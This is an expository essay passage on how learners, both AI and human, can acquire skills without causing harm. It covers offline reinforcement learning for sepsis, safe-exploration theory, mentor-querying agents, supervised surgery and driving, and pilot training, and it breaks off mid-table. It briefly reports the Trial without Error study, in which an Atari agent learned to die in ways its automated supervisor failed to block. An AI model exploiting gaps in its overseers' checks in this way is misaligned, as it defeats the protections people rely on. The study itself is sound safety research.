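Other researchers found the original result hard to replicate. Richard Walk and colleagues suspected that the passive kittens had paid less attention. In 1988 they kept kittens from walking around but gave them something interesting to watch, toy cars racing on a track, and those kittens still learned to tell the two sides apart. Attention may therefore explain at least some of the difference that Held and Hein attributed to movement.

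Even on Held and Hein's interpretation, the kittens needed to move but not to get hurt, because they learned to recognise a drop by walking in a carousel that didn't have one.

### Learning how to experiment

A learner can also use records to learn how to find things out. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines whether someone who had only read about past experiments could become a scientist and carry out new ones successfully.

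One experiment used an artificial world with five variables, A to E, some of which influenced others. The links changed from one round to the next. In each round, an expert program first changed every variable in turn and observed the effects. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and changed the variable that would best achieve it. A second program learned only by imitating recordings of the expert.

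In the recordings, D never influenced E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues tested the imitator in worlds where D was the strongest influence on E. The imitator ran the experiments, detected D's influence and used it, earning close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than did simpler rules such as repeating whatever had previously produced the highest value.

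In a second version with ten variables, only five mattered in each round, and a signal showed which ones. The imitator learned to experiment on just those five, including in combinations it had never seen the expert test. Lampinen and colleagues also showed a few examples of experiments, with explanations, to a language model trained only to predict text. The model could then apply the same strategy to new cases.

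The result is compatible with Ostrovski and colleagues' finding. Their passive program had to act on scores it could no longer correct, whereas the imitator could run new experiments during the test and use the results. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that these experiments were necessary, because observing the variables without changing them was not enough.

Unlike most learners, the imitator also had an effectively unlimited supply of recordings of near-perfect experiments, and its own experiments were harmless. Changing every variable to see what happens would be unacceptable if the variables were a patient's drug doses. Lampinen and colleagues' work suggests that a learner can acquire a method of investigation without acting, but it still has to use the method in the real world to discover anything new.

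### Sepsis treatment from hospital records

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give patients fluids through a vein and, if their blood pressure stays too low, drugs called *vasopressors* to raise it. *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports that more than 40% of patients with septic shock, the most severe form, die in hospital, and that doctors still disagree about the right balance of fluids and vasopressors.

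This disagreement makes sepsis an attractive case for offline reinforcement learning, because doctors have already tried different treatments. Researchers at Imperial College London used records of those treatments to develop the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of both. *AI Clinician optimal treatment*, which introduced the system, describes the variation in sepsis treatment as extreme and cites evidence that poor decisions lead to worse outcomes.

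*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes a system trained on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients treated in Boston between 2001 and 2012. The researchers divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and classified the patient's condition in each block as one of 750 states. The system then suggested doses of fluid and vasopressor for each block.

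Even a large record leaves little data in each group when divided this way. If each treatment has five dose levels, there are 25 combinations for each of the 750 states, or 18,750 in all. Doctors will have used some of those combinations very rarely, often because they considered them dangerous.

Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reported that the team had analysed the records of 96,000 US patients. It said that an AI system's treatment decisions matched or improved on the doctors' 98% of the time. That figure came from records, and no patient had received treatment chosen by the system.

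A policy is hard to evaluate on patients who received different treatment. Suppose the policy agrees with the doctors in 80% of four-hour blocks, independently from one block to the next. Three days contain 18 blocks, so only 1.8% of patients (0.8<sup>18</sup>), or about 300 of the 17,083, would have received the recommended treatment throughout. With 50% agreement, there would probably be none. Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes statistically, but the estimates may contain the same errors as the policy. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) describes a "severe evaluation challenge" for learned sepsis policies and proposes a new evaluation method and a reward that draws on treatment guidelines.

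A larger record wouldn't solve another problem, which is that doctors respond to things they don't write down. Suppose a drug has no effect at all, and that half of 200 patients are much sicker than the others in a way that doctors can see but the record doesn't show. The doctors give most of the sicker patients a high dose:

| | Sicker patients | Other patients | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
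| High dose | 40 of 80 die | 2 of 20 die | 42 of 100 |
| Low dose | 10 of 20 die | 8 of 80 die | 18 of 100 |

A program given only the totals will estimate that the low dose saves 24 lives per 100 patients. Pessimism doesn't prevent this mistake, because the records include plenty of cases of both doses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts such data with simulators, in which researchers can vary actions freely. In records of real decisions, people's choices often depend on unrecorded factors that also affect the outcome.

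The AI Clinician's developers and their colleagues have taken some steps towards clinical use. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia et al., 2022), they defined four hazards in sepsis treatment to help assess the system's safety. Checking for these hazards can identify advice that doctors already know to be dangerous, but it can't establish that patients would do better if doctors followed the system.

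The researchers also ran the system in "shadow mode", showing off-duty doctors its recommendations alongside patients' data, so it couldn't affect anyone's care. They then planned to run it in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. The registry entry for that study, *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), describes an observational study with a target of 64 participants, due to finish in June 2023, and lists its status as unknown. A study of that size and design could test whether the system works in a busy ward, but not whether it saves lives. A 2026 review, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, still says that such policies need careful validation, attention to causes and tests on new patients before hospitals use them.

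Newer systems rely on similar evidence. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* describes a policy learned from more than 3,500 patients' records and checked against nearly 11,000 others. Patients whose treatment happened to match its advice were less likely to die in hospital. As the example of the ineffective drug shows, this could happen even if the advice were useless. Changing the timing of vasopressors can also fail to help patients. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reports that using one of them, vasopressin, earlier did not reduce deaths from septic shock.

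VentPilot, a system published in October 2026, learned from the records of 3,002 patients to recommend ventilator settings. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) explains that VentPilot's developers then compared other patients according to how closely their care matched its recommendations. Patients with the closest match had 5.0 more days without a ventilator among 283 patients in Seoul, and 3.1 more among 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. The developers weighted the comparison to make it fairer, but nobody had assigned patients to treatment guided by VentPilot. To find out whether the system causes the improvement, a hospital would have to let it influence the care of randomly chosen patients, with doctors ready to overrule it.

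## Acting in the real world while preventing harm

A hospital that lets a program such as VentPilot influence patients' care has to let it act before anyone knows how good its advice is. The aim is then *safe exploration*, which means exploring without causing unacceptable harm. Researchers have proved that this is possible in some settings, but every proof relies on something the learner has from the start.

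### Heaven or Hell

In what Plaut and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem, a learner must make an irreversible choice between two untried actions. Suppose it earns 1 point a step forever in Heaven and nothing in Hell. In one possible world, the left-hand action leads to Heaven and the right-hand action to Hell, and in another they are swapped. The two worlds look identical until the learner moves, so it must choose left with the same probability, *p*, in both. On average it will earn *p* points a step in the first world and 1 − *p* in the second.

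Those two numbers add up to 1, so at least one of them is no more than a half. Someone who knew the right action would earn 1 point a step in either world, so over a million steps the learner earns at least half a million fewer points on average in at least one of the worlds. A better algorithm can't change this, because the learner has no information before the choice and can't use what it learns afterwards.

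Some theories avoid the problem by comparing the learner with the best it could do from its current state. By that standard, an agent in Hell, where no action is better than any other, scores perfectly, and a car that has killed someone can still get a perfect score for its driving afterwards. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and follows a separate path, so an agent that ends up in Hell scores badly.

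Other theories add an assumption that makes the wrong choice harmless or helps the learner to avoid it:

| Assumption | What the learner can do |
|---|---|
| Every mistake can be undone, or someone resets the learner after each attempt | Try both actions |
| The learner knows what is forbidden, or knows one safe policy | Avoid what is forbidden, or return to the safe policy in time |
| Similar actions have similar results | Move in small steps from actions known to be safe |
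| Doing nothing is always safe | Decline to act when the situation is unfamiliar |
| A mentor is available | Ask |

Trial and error works so well in a simulator because the simulator makes the first assumption true. On a real task, engineers usually have to combine several of the other assumptions.

### Limits on cost

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a large enough reward can outweigh any harm. Suppose the delivery cart gains 5 points per trip by driving close to the edge of the loading dock, but falls on one trip in 50 and loses 100 points. It loses an average of 2 points per trip from falls, so a program that maximises reward will take the risk.

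A *constrained decision problem* counts harm separately, as a cost with its own limit:

maximise J<sub>r</sub>(π) subject to J<sub>c</sub>(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J<sub>r</sub> is its expected total reward, J<sub>c</sub> is its expected total cost, and d is the limit on that cost. If each fall has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01 per trip, the cart can't drive close to the edge, however much time that would save.

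The limit applies to an average, though. A cart that falls on 10 of every 1,000 trips is within a limit of 0.01. Engineers could set the limit to zero, but the program would need a policy known to be incapable of causing a fall.

Many methods exceed even the average limit while they are learning. A common approach is to penalize each fall, raising the penalty when there are too many falls and lowering it when there are few. The penalty rises only after the cart has fallen too often. Some guarantees also average over all of training. If the cart falls five times in its first 100 trips and never in the next 900, its average is 0.005, half the limit, although it began at five times the limit.

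Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show that every policy their program tries will, with high probability, stay within the limit if the program starts with a policy known to be strictly below the limit. The gap between that first policy and the limit gives the program room to experiment. If such a policy exists but the program has to find it, the program will break the limit for a while, though the total excess stays below a fixed amount however long the training lasts.

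*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes SOOPER, a method that uses a policy known to be safe as a fallback. Engineers first train this cautious policy in a simulator or from records. Before each new action, the program makes a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the harm, measured as a number, from taking that action and then handing control to the cautious policy. If the estimate plus the harm so far would reach a set limit, the cautious policy takes over. With a limit of 10 and harm of 4 so far, the program could take an action with an estimate of 5 but not one with an estimate of 7. As the program collects data, its estimates become less pessimistic and it hands over control less often.

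Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. SOOPER stayed within the safety limit throughout, and after training it earned roughly twice as much reward as the cautious policy.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a similar car with a different safeguard. The program keeps several models of how the car might behave and uses only policies that meet the limit in all of them. The car also stayed within the limit and improved on its starting policy. When the researchers applied the limit only to the models' average prediction, the car did more during training of what the limit restricts.

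In that experiment, cost meant the energy the car lost by hitting the obstacle, so a car could nudge a tyre and still count as safe. That rule is sensible for tyres but would be unacceptable if the obstacle were a pedestrian. Both methods assume that the car returns to a starting position after each attempt, so they too depend partly on resets.

### Small steps from known ground

A fallback policy limits the damage, but the learner also needs a way to tell whether a new action is safe before trying it. The usual assumption is *smoothness*, meaning that a small change in the action or situation can change the result only by a limited amount.

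Suppose doctors measure a drug's safety margin, which is how far a patient's reaction is from the danger level. A margin below zero is unsafe. At 10 milligrams the margin is 0.6, and the doctors know that each extra milligram can lower it by at most 0.2. They can therefore raise the dose by 3 milligrams (0.6 ÷ 0.2) without the margin falling below zero. At 13 milligrams they measure a margin of 0.4, so they can add another 2. At 15 it is 0.1, so they can add only half a milligram. The upper end of the *safe set*, the range of doses they know to be safe, has risen from 10 milligrams to 15.5 without anyone receiving a dangerous dose.

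The general rule is that a new point is safe if

margin at a known point − L × distance to the new point ≥ 0

where L is the most the margin can fall per unit of distance. When measurements are noisy, the learner uses the lowest margin consistent with the data.

A safe set can grow only outwards from where it started. Some machines shake dangerously at medium speeds but run smoothly at higher ones. A program that started at low speed would stop below the dangerous range and never find the better setting above it. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, conclude that exploration probably won't reach a separate safe region unless someone restarts it there. Vignola and colleagues' guarantee is similarly limited to policies that the program can reach through an unbroken series of safe ones.

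Yang and colleagues also explain why some form of smoothness is necessary. The learner can collect data only inside its safe set, so it can't expand that set unless those data contain information about what lies outside.

The SEE method alternates between two steps. It first finds the largest set of actions that would be safe under every possibility it hasn't yet ruled out. It then explores that set and uses the results and the smoothness limit to rule out more possibilities. It stops when neither step changes anything.

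Yang and colleagues tried SEE on small simulated tasks, and it never broke a safety limit. In one, the program controlled an object's position by speeding it up or slowing it down, and SEE found the entire safe zone in eight rounds. In another, the program controlled a pendulum, and SEE found about 52% of the safe zone with the standard settings before stopping.

These results depended heavily on the information the program was given at the start. In the first task, the true value of L was 1.73. SEE found the whole safe zone when given a value of 1.90, but only about 1% of it when given 2.00. It was also given exact information about a small region, and without that it found only 0.04% of the safe zone. Engineers who don't know L have to guess high, because too low a value would make the program treat dangerous actions as safe, but a guess only slightly too high can leave it with almost nothing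 to explore.

A place can also be safe but impossible to leave, such as the bottom of a crater. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, use a Mars rover as their example. Their program adds a place to the safe set only if the rover can get there and back by a safe route. In tests on artificial grids and real Martian terrain data, the program found nearly three times as many safe places as an earlier method, with no safety violations. It also needed far less computing, which matters on a rover.

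The smoothness assumption can fail completely at a cliff. On the loading dock, one square is safe and the next is a fatal drop, so knowing that a square is safe doesn't show whether its neighbour is. The assumption holds if the cart measures its distance from the edge, which changes gradually as it moves. Whether a task is smooth therefore depends partly on what the learner can measure.

### Doing nothing

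A learner that can't tell whether an action is safe could decline to act. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that already has a policy for familiar situations. In each new situation, it can use that policy or do nothing. Doing nothing always scores zero, while using the policy earns at most 1 point but could lose any amount.

Liaw and Plaut proved that an agent that always acts the first time can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. If every situation is far from anything familiar, no method can guarantee a small average loss, because acting might be ruinous and the agent learns nothing by not acting. Between these extremes, their algorithm acts only in situations that aren't too unfamiliar, and stops acting where it finds that acting does harm. Its average loss then approaches zero.

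Real tasks don't always have a harmless way to stop. A surgeon can't safely stop halfway through an operation. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over, which its designers had intended it to do after a collision.

### What a mentor can guarantee

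A mentor can warn the agent about a ruinous action without anyone having to take it. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm works like this:

1. The agent predicts what the mentor would do, by combining the predictions of many possible policies. Policies that have matched the mentor's past answers count for more.
2. It searches its stored answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
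3. If even that situation is too different from the present one, the agent asks the mentor and copies the answer. Otherwise it takes the predicted action.
4. It also asks at random moments in familiar situations, to improve its predictions.

If the cart predicts "forward", for example, a nearby square where the mentor turned left doesn't count as support.

The definition of "too different" becomes stricter the longer the agent runs, because small risks add up. An agent that takes an extra risk of 1 in 1,000 at every step has a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe within 1,000 steps. The total extra risk therefore has to approach zero, not just the average per step. Plaut and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor's does approach zero as the planned number of steps grows.

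Their main theorem concerns two other quantities. One is the total reward by which the agent falls short of the mentor, and the other is the number of times it can expect to ask for help. If T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation, each of these grows no faster than roughly

T<sup>(2n+1)/(2n+2)</sup>

The exponent is always less than 1, so both quantities shrink towards zero as a share of T. But it gets very close to 1 when situations are complex. The following table leaves out constants and slower-growing factors:

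| Numbers needed to describe a situation (n) | Exponent | Bound for a million steps | Steps before the bound falls to 10% of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 32,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.833 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 10 | 0.955 | 534,000 | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 100 | 0.995 | 934,000 | 10<sup>202</sup> |

If one number is enough to describe the agent's situation, the agent might ask for help on about 3% of a million steps. If it takes 100 numbers, the theorem allows the agent to ask on 93% of them, which would leave it with little independence. Even a small black-and-white image, 64 by 64 pixels, takes 4,096 numbers to describe.

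The agent needs so much help because it must have a stored answer near every situation it might meet. If "near" means within about a tenth of the range, ten answers cover a line and 100 cover a square, but covering ten dimensions takes around ten billion. Danger doesn't cause this growth. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent in 2012 for tasks in which every mistake can be undone.

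These figures are upper limits. A real agent might need much less help, because real situations tend to resemble one another more than the theorem assumes, and because the agent could start with a record of the mentor's past decisions.

Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use because it takes too much computing and needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. In their example, a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray usually carries much the same risk of cancer as a 3.1-millimetre one. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, an agent that judged similarity by size would reuse the wrong answer. Engineers still have no reliable way to make a program recognise every unfamiliar situation.

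The agent also learns only from the mentor. The theory does not account for experiences that are harmful but not disastrous, such as a bad case of food poisoning, which may make a person more careful about food in general.

### A human who blocks mistakes

Instead of waiting for the agent to ask, a supervisor can watch everything and step in. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested this on programs learning to play three Atari video games. They chose an event in each game to count as a catastrophe:

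- In Pong, the player's paddle moved too close to the bottom of the screen.
- In Space Invaders, the player shot its own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, the player lost a life on the first level.

For about four and a half hours, a researcher watched a slowed-down game and blocked every action that was about to cause a catastrophe. The team then trained a second program, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions. The Blocker took over from the human for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at normal speed.

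Programs without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Supervised programs caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. This was an early demonstration that a program can learn by trial and error while supervision prevents the worst errors.

The Blocker worked less well in Road Runner, where losing a life at the right moment let the player repeat the first level and earn points more easily. The program could therefore score more by dying in ways that the Blocker missed. After 16 million frames, it learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. The Blocker apparently didn't classify this position as dangerous, and the death rate rose almost to the level without supervision.

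The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training data and retrained it. The death rate then fell to one per 10,000 frames, compared with one per 200 without supervision. That rate would still be disastrous in a task where deaths were real.

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the program could gain from the game, yet the program never stopped causing catastrophes, because it forgot how to avoid them. Once it had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it stopped receiving penalties, and further training gradually changed what it had learned. Its probability of making the forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 0.3. A program that keeps learning may therefore need protection long after it seems to have learned to avoid catastrophes.

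Human supervision was also too slow to extend to harder tasks. In Pong, the researcher took 0.8 seconds to judge each frame, one frame in 166 showed an attempted catastrophe, and the Blocker, the automatic supervisor, needed about 120 such examples. That comes to a little over four hours (0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds). Training the Blocker takes longer when the learner is safer, because examples are rarer. If the program had attempted a catastrophe only once in 100,000 frames, collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

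The experiment was also easier than many real tasks because the researchers chose only catastrophes that someone could prevent at the last moment. A cataract surgeon's supervisor often can't step in that late.

### Supervised surgeons and safety drivers

Beginners cause more complications than experts even when they are supervised. UK trainee eye surgeons normally work under supervision, yet the least experienced rupture the lens capsule about three times as often as consultants.

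*Association Between Operative Autonomy of Surgical Residents and Patient Outcomes* (Oliver, Kunac and colleagues, 2022) compared operations at US veterans' hospitals. Patients did no worse when a resident operated without the senior surgeon taking part than when the two operated together.

Senior surgeons step back when the case is simple and they trust the resident, so the comparison shows that they usually judge well when to do so, not that supervision is useless. To measure how much harm supervision itself prevents, a hospital would have to withdraw it at random, which would be unethical.

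Carmakers can use simulation to estimate how many collisions human supervision prevents, without putting anyone at risk. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, tested its cars for years with a *safety driver*, an employee who sat at the wheel ready to take over. In a 2020 report on about 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all with a safety driver, Waymo counted 18 real collisions and minor contacts. Its engineers also simulated what would have happened if the drivers had not taken over, and found another 29. By that estimate, the drivers prevented about six in ten of the collisions the cars would otherwise have had.

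Safety drivers can fail too. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. As a learner improves, its supervisor has less to do and finds it harder to pay attention.

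Waymo began offering the public taxi rides without safety drivers in Phoenix in October 2020. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, with a confidence interval from 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because serious crashes are rare. By September 2025 the company had recorded 127 million driverless miles and estimated the reduction at about 90%.

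These cars did much of their learning on public roads, where safety drivers prevented many collisions. They also learned from a huge amount of simulated driving, so their record isn't evidence that supervised road driving alone would have been enough.

### How long a clean record has to be

At some point the supervisor has to leave, and someone must decide whether the learner's record is good enough. Suppose the learner has done no harm in N independent trials. If its true rate of harm were p, the chance of such a record would be (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. To rule out a given rate with 95% confidence, that chance has to be no more than 5%, which requires

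N ≈ 3 ÷ p

If a learner completes n trials without doing harm, its true rate of harm is probably below about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Showing that a learner does harm less than once in 1,000 trials therefore takes about 3,000 trials without any harm. A surgeon who completes 50 operations without a rupture has shown only that the true rupture rate is probably below about 6%.

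To show from a perfect record that a trainee ruptures no more capsules than a consultant, a hospital would need about 390 operations in a row without a rupture (3 divided by the consultants' rate of 0.0077). A trainee exactly as good as a consultant would have only a 5% chance of achieving that. The hospital could instead allow for a few ruptures and compare the rates, but it would then need even more operations.

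The rule applies only if the trials resemble the work the learner will do later. A trainee's record on easy eyes doesn't meet this condition. A record built under supervision doesn't either, because it measures the learner and the supervisor together. Engineers would have to count each rescue as a failure, or simulate what would have happened without it, as Waymo did. If they update the software, the old record is no longer direct evidence about the new version.

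Measuring the rates of the rarest and worst harms takes an enormous amount of testing. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

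At the same rate, human drivers would average about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles, so even a record with no deaths over that distance would prove little. Serious injuries are much more common, so Waymo could show a difference in serious crashes long before it had driven far enough to show one in deaths.

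## Which skills seem to need real consequences

Rare events are hard to measure and to practise for. A surgeon can finish training after handling a serious complication only a few times, and many airline pilots retire without ever having an engine fail on take-off with passengers aboard. Skills for recovering from such emergencies are therefore among the most likely to need live practice. People make similar claims about staying calm in danger, good judgement, dealing with others and learning from one's own failures.

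Live practice doesn't have to include harm, so for each skill we can ask whether the learner needs a real action, a real outcome or an actual injury.

### Rescuing an operation that has gone wrong

When the lens capsule ruptures during cataract surgery, the vitreous gel behind it can escape into the front of the eye. The surgeon then has to perform an *anterior vitrectomy*, cutting up the escaped gel and sucking it out without tugging on the retina.

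British trainees rarely perform vitrectomies, according to *A model for anterior vitrectomy in real patients* (Wilde, Awad and colleagues, 2024). They must complete 350 cataract operations to qualify, but the curriculum sets no minimum number of vitrectomies. Wilde and colleagues cite a survey in which trainees who had done more than 350 cataract operations had performed an average of 3.5 vitrectomies, and none more than seven.

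Only 9.1% of trainees in the survey felt confident managing a ruptured capsule, yet 18.5% felt able to manage one without help when vitreous had escaped. Escaped vitreous makes the problem harder, so the second figure should be lower, and the wording of the questions probably affected the answers. Confidence is also an imperfect guide to skill. Still, three or four attempts is very little practice for an operation that can save someone's sight.

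The shortage is a side effect of safer training. Trainees now rupture so few capsules that they seldom have to manage a rupture. The problem continues after they qualify, because a consultant who does 300 cataract operations a year at the current rupture rate will face only about two ruptures in that time, perhaps with nobody in the room to take over.

Trainees can already practise the rescue for a ruptured capsule on a simulator. The surgeon can also close the eye and send the patient to a retinal specialist, but Wilde and colleagues say the delay prolongs recovery and adds to the risk of complications. They suggest rehearsing the rescue during a different operation that needs the same steps.

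After repairing a retina, surgeons sometimes fill the eye with silicone oil and remove it later. If the patient also has a cataract, a trainee can deal with both through the front of the eye:

1. The trainee removes the clouded lens and deliberately cuts a neat round opening in the back of the capsule to let the oil out.
2. A thin layer of vitreous usually still blocks the oil. A surgeon would normally just puncture it, but the trainee removes it with the vitrectomy instruments, and so learns how to position them and what the different settings do.
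3. The trainee lets the oil out, then practises placing an artificial lens in front of the capsule, as a surgeon may have to do after a rupture.

Large UK hospitals could do 12 to 18 of these oil-removal operations in six months, so even a trainee who did half of them would get more practice than most now get in their whole training. The trainee operates on a real eye, and the patient needed the oil removed anyway. But Wilde and colleagues give no results for patients and report only that trainees found the practice useful. They also acknowledge that there is very little vitreous to remove.

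The rehearsal leaves out the first step of a real rescue, noticing the rupture, because the trainee has just cut the opening and knows it is there. A surgeon who misses a tear and carries on can make it larger. Wilde and colleagues recommend that trainees go on to supervised operations on eyes in which vitreous is likely to escape, such as those with an injured lens. Those trainees would face a real complication, but they would still be expecting it.

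### Emergencies that come as a surprise

Airline pilots can also fail to recognise an emergency that they know how to handle. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes an experiment in which the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. The emergencies included a stall and an engine failure. All 18 pilots responded correctly when the emergencies unfolded as they did in training, but the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies unfolded in unfamiliar ways.

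Geven's explanation was that ordinary drills don't give pilots practice at recognising the many forms an emergency can take. Everyday flying evidently hadn't taught these pilots to recognise them either, presumably because real emergencies are rare.

In 2018, researchers in the Netherlands tested whether less predictable simulator practice would help. Twenty airline pilots each flew 14 practice runs in a simulated twin-engine light aircraft, and in every run either an engine or the rudder failed. Ten of the pilots always knew in advance what would fail. The other ten at first knew only that something would go wrong. They practised the failures in a mixed order, and the wind and the engine that stopped also varied.

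In the main test, one engine gradually lost power during take-off and the rudder later lost most of its effect. To land safely, the pilots had to work out to come in fast or use very little power, which neither group had practised. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable training. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control of the simulated aircraft.

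Both groups also faced a false speed reading, unrelated to the practice, and coped about equally well. The varied practice therefore seems to have taught pilots how an aircraft behaves with uneven power, not how to deal with surprises in general. The practice took about half an hour and the test followed soon afterwards, so nobody knows how long the benefit would last. But the pilots did learn to handle a partly new emergency without real danger.

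Fear is harder to reproduce in a simulator because the pilot knows nobody will die. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, distinguish startle from surprise. Startle is a reflex and a burst of stress in response to a sudden threat. Surprise comes from an event that doesn't fit the pilot's expectations and takes effort to explain.

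Chen and colleagues had 26 pilots each fly eight simulated flights. On one, lightning struck with a flash and a clap of thunder. On another, heavy cargo broke loose with a loud scraping noise and threw the nose upwards. While dealing with these events, the pilots listened to numbers and clicked a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. Pilots who reported being more startled responded more slowly. The researchers found no clear effect of surprise and call for more realistic ways to produce it.

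A simulator can therefore startle pilots enough to slow their thinking. The experiment doesn't show whether repeated practice would reduce the effect, or how the stress compares with that of a real emergency.

Some researchers have tried teaching pilots a routine for recovering from a shock. *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise* (2024) describes techniques that combine a breathing exercise with a fresh check of the situation, and it cites simulator tests in which they helped. But it may be difficult to get pilots to use such a routine. In *Pilot Evaluations of a Non-Verbal Startle and Surprise Management Method* (2019), Landman, Groen and colleagues taught a routine to 38 airline pilots by video. Only seven used it in the simulator exercise that followed, perhaps because startled pilots don't remember it, and many doubted that it would be practical in normal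 operations.

The view that only real danger teaches people to control panic rests mostly on personal experience. A veteran pilot writing for the aviation website Code7700 (2020) argues that people don't know how they will perform until something goes badly wrong in the real world. The pilot, who once lost an engine during take-off in a US Air Force Boeing 707, says lectures and simulator practice alone can't prepare anyone to deal with panic.

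This may be true, but pilots who handled their first emergency badly are less likely to have survived to write about it. An airline couldn't use real emergencies as a training method anyway. And if the argument is right, pilots need to feel real danger, which they can do in an emergency where nobody gets hurt.

### When experience produces good judgement

Some experienced people seem to know what to do without working it out. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined this ability in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under extreme time pressure. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

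Researchers have concluded that people develop reliable intuition only if the situation contains dependable clues to what is going on and they have enough opportunity to learn those clues, including good feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

Both conditions can hold when nothing serious is at stake. A chess master may need 10,000 hours of practice and learn to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, without their mistakes harming anyone.

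High stakes don't guarantee good judgement. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed research on how well experienced people perform in different occupations. Chess players, astronomers, accountants, test pilots and livestock judges were among those who did well, while stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts did poorly, even though mistakes in those jobs can ruin lives. The occupations differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the stakes, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that serious consequences are what make people learn.

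Live practice often gives poor feedback. A cataract surgeon sees a rupture immediately and can connect it with the movement that caused it. But a detached retina may appear weeks later, when the surgeon has done many other operations and another doctor may be treating the patient. A college admissions officer never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done.

Feedback from real outcomes can also be prompt, clear and misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls situations with misleading feedback *wicked environments*. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century doctor known for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, then moved on to the next patient with unwashed hands. The predictions came true because the doctor was spreading the disease. The consequences were real and serious, but each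 new case made the doctor more confident in a skill that didn't exist.

Sometimes, though, real outcomes provide information that isn't available anywhere else. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, but couldn't at first explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which had never appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

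A simulator built before that research would have left out those signs, because its designers wouldn't have known about them. The nurses had to learn them from real babies, but they did so by watching illnesses develop, and nothing in the account suggests that they had to injure a patient first. The researchers then used the signs to create a training programme for new nurses, who could learn them without spending years in the unit.

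### Surgeons' own failures and other people's

The strongest claim for learning through harm is that people learn best from their own failures. KC, Staats and Gino tested this in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (2013), using records of 6,516 operations by 71 Massachusetts heart surgeons who were learning to bypass blocked arteries without stopping the heart. The records covered almost every such operation in the state between 1999 and 2009. They counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital afterwards.

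KC and colleagues estimated how a patient's risk of dying depended on how many of the surgeon's earlier patients had lived or died, and on the results of other surgeons at the same hospital. They adjusted for the patient's age and illnesses, for the date, and for lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals. Their estimates imply the following changes in the odds that the next patient would die:

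| Each additional earlier case | Change in the odds of death |
|---|---|
| Surgeon's own patient survived | −0.7% |
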